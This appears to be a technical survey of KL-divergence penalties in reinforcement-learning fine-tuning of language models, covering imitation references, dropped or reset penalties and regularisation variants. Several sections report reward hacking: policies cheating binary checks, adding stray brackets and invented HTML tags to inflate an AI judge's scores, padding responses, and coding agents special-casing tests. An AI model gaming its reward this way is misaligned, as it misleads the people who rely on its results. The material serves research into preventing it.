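| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same as actions | 16.94 |

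For glucose, the penalty on actions prevented the disaster but did not improve on the reference, while the occupancy penalties brought true reward close to the −43.4 of a policy trained on the true reward. In traffic control the differences were small, and an occupancy penalty that compared only situations did worse than the penalty on actions. Each figure is for the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, a strength developers could not normally identify. Occupancy is also harder to measure, and Laidlaw and colleagues had to train a second network to estimate it.

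In single-turn RLHF the distinction disappears, because the prompt is the only situation and the whole response is the action. The distinction returns when a model holds long conversations or uses tools. Even then, the KL divergence summed over all steps is an upper bound on the KL divergence between occupancy measures. In the wrong-turn example, this sum is 2.9 nats. Averaging over steps is dangerous because it makes a decisive change look negligible in a long episode.

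Changing the KL penalty to compare occupancy measures does not solve the heavy-tail problem, because that divergence can also approach zero while reward grows. The forum post therefore treats the two proposals as complementary.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, call the theorem's worst-case guarantee weak. They calculate the worst true reward consistent with the correlation and train the policy to maximise it. In the example with k = 0.8, the worst case is a true gain of 0.26, so the earlier bound of 0.22 was somewhat too low. Their policies had better worst-case returns, the quantity the method optimises, in five environments. The method needs a value for the correlation, which developers can only guess. The correlation also does not constrain rewards in situations that the reference policy never visits.

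### References that learned by imitation

The discussion so far has assumed a trustworthy reference, but in practice the reference is a model that learned to imitate people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy can be close to an imitator without being close to the people it imitates. Suppose people never take a certain harmful action and the imitator gives it a probability of 0.1%. Supervised training minimises the KL divergence of the people's behaviour from the imitator, which here is only 0.001 nats. A policy that takes the action half the time has a divergence of 2.8 nats from the imitator but an infinite divergence from the people.

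Cohen and colleagues argue that in a situation unlike any in its training data, a careful imitator cannot rule out every action that people would never take, so it assigns some probability to such actions. Reinforcement learning can then amplify whichever of them earn reward. The risk is greatest for simple behaviours, which a learner that prefers simple explanations is least likely to rule out. They add that policies with nearly maximal reward are often simple, since "find whatever maximises this reward" is a short instruction.

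They make this precise for an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of its data and halves an explanation's initial weight for each extra bit in its program. Take any explanation that fits the data so far, and add an exception: once a certain new event occurs, act so as to earn nearly maximal reward. The altered explanation fits the past equally well, because the event has never happened. If the exception takes L bits to write, the imitator must give it at least about 2^(−L) of the weight. A policy that follows the exception is then at most L · log 2 nats from the imitator, or 14 nats for 20 bits. (The paper divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser bound.)

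The bound covers all of the policy's future behaviour, however long, and does not depend on how safely the people behaved. More training data helps only by including simple events that would otherwise be new. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

An experiment tested for the effect using Mixtral-8x7B, a pretrained language model, as the reference policy. The trained policy played a teacher in a written conversation with Mixtral as the student, and a sentiment classifier rewarded the teacher for positive replies from the student. Each episode ended at 256 tokens. The network's design kept the total KL divergence within a budget of 10 or 20 nats per episode.

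When allowed 20 nats of KL divergence, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Empty turns used so few tokens that many of these scores fit into one episode. Most of the divergence came from the first few turns. Once the transcript contained several empty turns, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so continuing the pattern added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher did this only part of the time.

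GPT-3.5 rated the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat policy's in 88.7% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat policy's in 84.7%. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 (about e¹⁰) real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the 10-nat policy was further from the human data than from the model trained on that data.

They also ran longer episodes with the same total budget, which lowered the divergence per token. The 10-nat policy was silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat policy was silent more often. A low divergence per token therefore doesn't show that a long response is safe, because a brief divergence may be enough to move the policy away from normal behaviour permanently.

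The experiment tests only part of the argument. It does not test the claim that the best-scoring policies are simple, because silence was simple for some reason other than maximising reward. Mixtral also only loosely resembles the ideal imitator, which is impossible to compute. It had not been fine-tuned on conversations, and a reference that had learned to answer students might give silence a much lower probability.

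Cohen and colleagues propose keeping KL but changing the reference. They prove that an agent constrained by total variation distance, another common measure, raises the probability only of reward-maximising actions, even when the reference is perfect. A finite KL divergence at least keeps the probability of an action at zero if the reference never takes it. Their new reference is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible explanation of the data assigns to it. These probabilities can sum to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the agent stops and asks a person for help. PEPO takes a similar minimum over an ensemble but rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

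If the true description of the people's behaviour is among the plausible explanations, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the people do. Any policy within b nats of the imitator is then within b nats of the people's behaviour. Nobody has found a practical way to train such an imitator for language. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble might approximate it, but they hesitate to rely on one where mistakes could be catastrophic, because its members might all miss the explanation that matters.

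## Fixed, moving and absent reference policies

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the usual reference policy with a more cautious one. Many developers of reasoning models have instead loosened the constraint, either by letting the reference follow the policy during training or by training without a reference. How safe this is depends on what else restrains the policy and how easily the policy can exploit flaws in the reward.

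### Three policies to stay close to

The KL penalties discussed so far tie the policy to its starting model. PPO and GRPO also limit each round of updates by clipping. Once a token's probability has changed by more than a set fraction in the rewarded direction, that token stops contributing to the gradient. Clipping therefore keeps the policy close to where it was at the start of the round.

In simple set-ups that version also wrote the responses in the batch, but large systems often separate the two roles. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) explains why. An agent that uses tools may need minutes to finish a task, so the machines that generate text keep using an old copy of the policy while training continues. These machines also run different numerical routines from the trainer, so their probabilities differ slightly from the trainer's even when the weights are identical.

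| Policy to stay close to | When it changes | What closeness limits |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Never | Total change over the whole run |
| Policy before the current round of updates | Every round | Change in one round |
| Policy that wrote the responses | Whenever the generating machines receive a new copy | Mismatch between the training data and the policy |

Only using the starting model as the reference bounds total drift. With an upper clipping limit of 28%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise to about 1.28% in one round. If every round raises it by the full 28%, it reaches about 12% after 10 rounds and near certainty after 19.

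Zhang's method penalises divergence from the policy that wrote the responses, which also serves as the reference. The optimal policy then satisfies

β · log[π(y|x) / π_sampler(y|x)] = R(x, y) − c(x),

where π_sampler is the policy that wrote the response, R is the reward and c(x) is a constant for each prompt. Training reduces the squared difference between the two sides. For example, if half of the sampler's answers are correct, a correct answer earns 1 and β = 1, then the policy should make each correct answer 1.46 times as likely as the sampler did. The method needs no importance weights, because the older policy's probabilities are already part of the equation. But the generating machines later receive the improved policy, and the next updates start from there, so nothing in the penalty holds the policy near the original model.

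### Why many reasoning recipes dropped the penalty

An influential example is DAPO, a recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University for training Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that RLHF adjusts a model's behaviour without moving it far, whereas learning to reason at length can require a large departure from the starting model. They therefore set β to zero. They also replaced the reward model with an answer key to avoid reward hacking.

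A rough calculation shows that a KL penalty can fall mostly on changes that have little to do with correctness. If the reference policy solves a problem 1% of the time, a trained policy can solve it every time at a divergence of only 4.6 nats. At β = 0.001 the penalty is 0.0046, which is trivial beside a reward of 1 for a correct answer. But real training also changes wording and style. A drift of 0.05 nats per token over a 10,000-token solution adds up to 500 nats and a penalty of 0.5, half the reward.

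*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that if the reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio between a target distribution and the reference, the optimal policy is exactly that target despite the penalty, however far it is from the reference. An answer key does not supply such a reward, because every correct solution gets the same reward.

DAPO reached 50% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 30% for plain GRPO. DeepSeek had reported 47% for the same base model after twice as many training steps. Yu and colleagues added their changes one at a time:

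| Change | AIME 2024 score (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore responses cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 | 38 |
| Penalise overlong responses gradually | 41 |
| Weight all tokens equally | 42 |
| Skip prompts that the model always or never solves | 50 |

Removing the KL penalty is not one of the steps, so the 20-point gain is not evidence that removing it helps. The higher clipping limit also served part of the penalty's purpose by keeping responses more varied. Under plain GRPO, they had quickly become nearly identical.

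*UloRL* (2025), which trains models to write very long outputs, follows DAPO in removing the KL term. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), the recipes in the technical reports for GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 also drop it, while the one for Kimi K2 keeps it. DeepSeek-V3.2 also kept a KL term. These choices alone don't show whether training works better with or without the term.

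Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*. To test whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new or only raises the probability of answers that were already likely, they trained models of 3 and 4 billion parameters with four objectives. These were a correctness reward alone, a reward for answers with high probability under the base model, imitation of a sharpened base model, and a correctness reward with a KL penalty towards that sharpened model. Sharpening means raising every response's probability to a power α and rescaling.

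The correctness reward alone, with β = 0, gave stable training and good accuracy. Qwen2.5-3B finished at 66.9% on Math-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Rewarding likely answers took the same model to 63.5% at its best checkpoint, but accuracy then collapsed to 19.6% because short responses tend to have higher probabilities and the model learned to write very short ones. With the KL penalty, accuracy and stability improved as β fell.

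That last result supports a small β, but it is weaker evidence against an ordinary reference than it appears. For α above 1, the sharpened reference favours short responses. If a short answer is 100 times as likely as a long one under the base model, it is 10,000 times as likely at α = 2. Regularising strongly towards such a reference does damage that regularising towards the unsharpened model might not. The accuracy figures also count only one attempt per problem, so they would not reveal a loss of variety.

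### What a penalty still offers

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the objective does not refer to the base model when β = 0. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, every policy that is always correct is optimal. Such a policy may write varied, readable solutions or a single unreadable one. Matrenok and colleagues therefore call KL regularisation a prerequisite for a non-degenerate optimal policy.

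Their method KAPPO, which puts the prompt-specific β for k attempts into practice, depends on it. Before training, it samples answers from the reference to estimate the success rate on each prompt, and then solves an equation for the optimal rate. With β = 0.1, the solutions are:

| Success rate of the reference | Optimal rate, one attempt | Optimal rate, four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 51% |
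| 50% | 99.995% | 72% |

A 72% success rate per attempt already gives a 99% chance that one of four attempts succeeds, so concentrating the policy further barely improves the objective. Without a KL term, the objective no longer limits concentration, because a policy that is always correct is optimal for any number of attempts. Matrenok and colleagues report that k controlled how concentrated their models became in mathematics and programming. Their method needed only one response per prompt at a time and matched a method that needs several.

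Narrowing tends to occur in practice as well as at the ideal optimum. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, traces it to the vectors a model uses to represent text. In Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-3B, the vectors for different texts pointed in broadly similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.61 and 0.66. When the similarity is positive, one component of each update raises the rewarded token more than any other token, even after unrelated text. Because the model sampled that token itself, the update tends to strengthen the model's existing preferences.

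### Resetting the reference

Developers can keep the penalty and still allow large changes by periodically replacing the reference with the current policy. ProRL, a 2025 method for long training runs, does this when the reward stops rising. The replacements are meant to prevent the KL term from growing until it dominates the reward.

Two steps show what resets do to the optimum. Starting from π₀, the first stage leads to π₁ ∝ π₀ · exp(r/β). After the reset, π₁ is the reference, and the second stage leads to

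π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(r/β) ∝ π₀ · exp(2r/β).

This is the optimal policy for the original reference with β halved. More generally, Ackermann and colleagues derive that i stages, each trained to its optimum, are equivalent to one stage with a penalty of β/i.

In the earlier example with a mis-scored response, β = 2 held that response to a probability of 0.10. Keeping β at 2 but resetting the reference gives the following:

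| Stage | Equivalent β | Probability of the mis-scored response | KL from current reference | KL from starting model | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.127 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 1.95 | 0.093 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.34 | 4.06 | 0.021 |

In the third stage, the divergence from the current reference falls while true reward collapses. Anyone who resets the reference should therefore keep measuring the divergence from the original model.

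But resets can work better than this calculation suggests. Ackermann and colleagues trained Pythia and Qwen2.5 models to summarise Reddit posts and used a large reward model to provide the true reward. The table shows how often the reward model preferred the policy's summary to the dataset's.

| Win rate (%) | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | 62.2 | 68.5 | 54.1 | 82.5 |
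| Reference resets | 78.1 | 76.4 | 70.2 | 82.0 |

Resets appear to do more than weaken the penalty, since no fixed β matched them for Pythia 1B. Lowering β to β/i in stage i while keeping the original reference helped, but did not match resets either.

The difference must lie in the path training takes. Ackermann and colleagues observed that when training continued after the reward had levelled off, the gradient shrank and the proxy became more accurate on the policy's own responses. They conclude that resets lead the policy to flat regions, where small changes to its weights barely change the reward, and that sharp peaks in the proxy are more likely to be errors. However, resets need many more gradient steps, and the benefit did not extend to general instructions. On those, resets scored 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% with three sizes of Qwen2.5, against 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% for a fixed reference.

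### Regularising towards the start and the present

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, replace sudden resets with a continuous compromise. They argue that a KL penalty towards the initial policy π₀, combined with clipping around the current policy π_t, confines each update to the region near both. As the two policies separate, that region shrinks. Their objective instead subtracts

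β · [α · KL(π‖π₀) + (1 − α) · KL(π‖π_t)]

from the reward, which is equivalent to a single penalty towards a reference proportional to π₀^α · π_t^(1−α).

Each update multiplies the log density ratio relative to π₀ by 1 − α and then adds r/β, apart from a constant for each prompt. If every step reaches its optimum and the reward keeps its scale, the log ratio settles at r/(αβ). The final policy is then the optimum for an ordinary penalty against the starting model, with strength αβ. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, two of the values that He and colleagues tested, that strength is only 0.005. With α = 0, the log ratio keeps growing at every step.

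The DAR algorithm turns each step into supervised training on the policy's own responses. It weights each response by (π₀/π_t)^α · exp(A/β), where A is the response's reward minus the average reward for that prompt. At α = 0.1, the first factor cuts a response's weight by 37% if the response has become 100 times as likely as it was at the start.

He et al. trained Qwen2-7B on summarisation, helpfulness and harmlessness, using a larger model's judgements as the reward and GPT-4 Turbo as the evaluator. On average, DAR beat the initial policy in 92.4% of comparisons, GRPO in 85.2% and PPO in 78.8%. Most of DAR's lead over GRPO came from summarisation, where DAR scored 98.3% and GRPO 83.0%. On harmlessness, they scored 85.8% and 85.5%. DAR also changes the training algorithm, so comparing PPO with both KL terms to standard PPO is a fairer test of the penalty. On helpfulness, PPO with both KL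 terms and no clipping won 58.5% of direct comparisons with standard PPO.

They also report that DAR earns more reward for a given amount of regularisation. However, they measure regularisation by the weighted mixture in the formula above for DAR, and by the divergence from the initial policy for the other methods. At α = 0.1, the mixture counts only a tenth of DAR's divergence from its initial policy, so the comparison favours DAR.

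Lowering α improved the results but lengthened the responses. At α = 0, with no pull towards the initial policy, He and colleagues saw reward hacking. Responses were needlessly long, and 8% never produced the token that ends a response. A weak pull towards the initial policy was enough to avoid this.

### Correcting the policy's own answers

Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, keep the original model as the reference but use it as an editor. The policy writes a response, and the reference model edits it under instructions to copy whatever is right and make minimal corrections. If the edited version earns a higher reward, an SFT loss trains the policy towards it. The reference model leaves a good response unchanged, so the policy receives no correction, however far the response's style has moved from the reference.

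Ma and colleagues compared the refiner with a KL penalty and with no constraint, using PPO on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Under the KL penalty, reward and divergence both levelled off early. With no constraint, the reward rose and then dropped suddenly while the divergence jumped. With the refiner, reward and divergence both kept rising. This supports the claim that a penalty stabilises training, but Ma and colleagues had deliberately raised the learning rate until PPO with a default KL penalty began to collapse. At a lower learning rate, training might have needed no constraint.

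They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model and averaged its results on four programming benchmarks. DAPO raised the average score from 25.2% to 29.3%. Adding the refiner raised it to 33.0% but took 48% more training time. DAPO normally has no KL term, but the settings list a KL coefficient of 0.01 for the DAPO baseline, so the baseline may have included a KL penalty.

The refiner protects against broken text better than against reward hacking. The same reward that trains the policy also determines which edits are kept, so the process would keep an edit that exploits flaws in the tests and reject a legitimate edit to a response that already exploits them.

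### How far on-policy training moves by itself

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning stays near its starting point even without a penalty, a principle they call RL's Razor. In their experiments with language models and a robotics model, reinforcement learning preserved more of the models' earlier abilities than supervised fine-tuning did at similar performance on a new task. Forgetting increased with the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task. In a small image-classification experiment, supervised training on labels chosen to minimise that divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, consistent with their view that forgetting depends on the divergence rather than the algorithm.

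This is because reinforcement learning can reinforce only responses that the policy already produces, whereas supervised examples can come from anywhere. Suppose the reference gives one correct solution a probability of 0.30, another correct solution 0.10 and wrong answers 0.60. The table compares three ways of reaching 99% accuracy. The gradient row assumes exact gradients and an independent logit for each response.

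| Policy | Common solution | Rare solution | Wrong answers | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest possible | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.86 |
| Gradient ascent on the reward | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1.02 |
| Imitation of the rare solution | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 2.23 |

Gradient ascent ends much nearer to the reference policy than imitating an unusual solution does, but it still moves further away than the minimum. It raises the probability of common responses faster than that of rare ones, so the common solution goes from three times as likely as the rare one to 24 times as likely. A policy can therefore lose much of its variety while diverging only slightly from the reference.

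The tendency also does not guarantee stable training. Lambert's run with β = 0 remained stable for about a million responses, whereas Ma and colleagues' unconstrained run broke down. A policy that keeps its old abilities may also still exploit a faulty reward, since the nearest policy with a perfect score may earn that score by exploiting the reward's flaws.

### Reward hacking without a penalty

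A binary check limits some kinds of overoptimisation. A reward model can score a bad response far above any good one, but a response that passes a binary check by cheating only ties with a correct answer. Suppose the reference solves a problem honestly 1% of the time and passes by cheating 4% of the time. The KL-regularised optimum multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so cheating stays four times as common as honest success at every β. At β = 0.5, the policy succeeds honestly 6% of the time and cheats 22% of the time. At β = 0.1, the figures are 20% and 80%. The penalty limits the amount of cheating but doesn't favour honest answers over it. If the reference had cheated only once in a million responses, honest answers would far outnumber cheating at the optimum for any β.

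Ackermann and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with and without a penalty. In one set of runs, correctness was checked against an answer key. In the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model was given the correct solution and graded each answer from 1 to 5. Both versions also gave up to 3 points for following the required format, but at most 2 for correctness. The table shows true accuracy on test questions.

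| Reward and policy size | Before training | β = 0 | β = 0.05 | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Answer key, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language-model judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language-model judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the answer key, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points and barely changed the larger one's. With the judge, removing the penalty badly damaged the larger model. Unpenalised policies learned to add stray brackets and invented HTML tags, which raised the judge's scores while accuracy fell. Dropping the penalty is therefore much less risky with a strict answer key than with a judge that the policy can mislead, even if that judge knows the answer.

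Gradient regularisation, the method in the last column, uses no reference policy. It penalises the squared size of the reward's gradient, which steers training directly towards the flat regions that resets seemed to reach. It had the highest accuracy in every row. Ackermann and colleagues did not tune its strength or β for these runs, and a better β might have narrowed the gap. They also warn that a proxy could be wrong over a wide, flat region, in which case the method might encourage reward hacking.

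Rewards based on an answer key can still distort training. On the harder MATH dataset, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with β = 0 improved on every difficulty group for the first 250 steps. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest group but fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest. Ackermann and colleagues consider this a mild form of reward hacking, in which the policy gains reward on easy questions at the expense of hard ones. They did not test a KL penalty in this comparison, so it is unknown whether one would have helped.

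Of these studies, the judge experiment comes closest to a controlled test of β under a reward that the policy can game. It compares only two values of β, on small models that answer one question at a time, with three random seeds for the 0.5B runs. Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison for large coding agents, which can sometimes edit or special-case the tests that grade them. The experiments of Ackermann, He, Ma and their colleagues also measured quality only on the kinds of task used in training, so they do not show whether a KL penalty prevents narrow training from changing a model's behaviour on other kinds of task.
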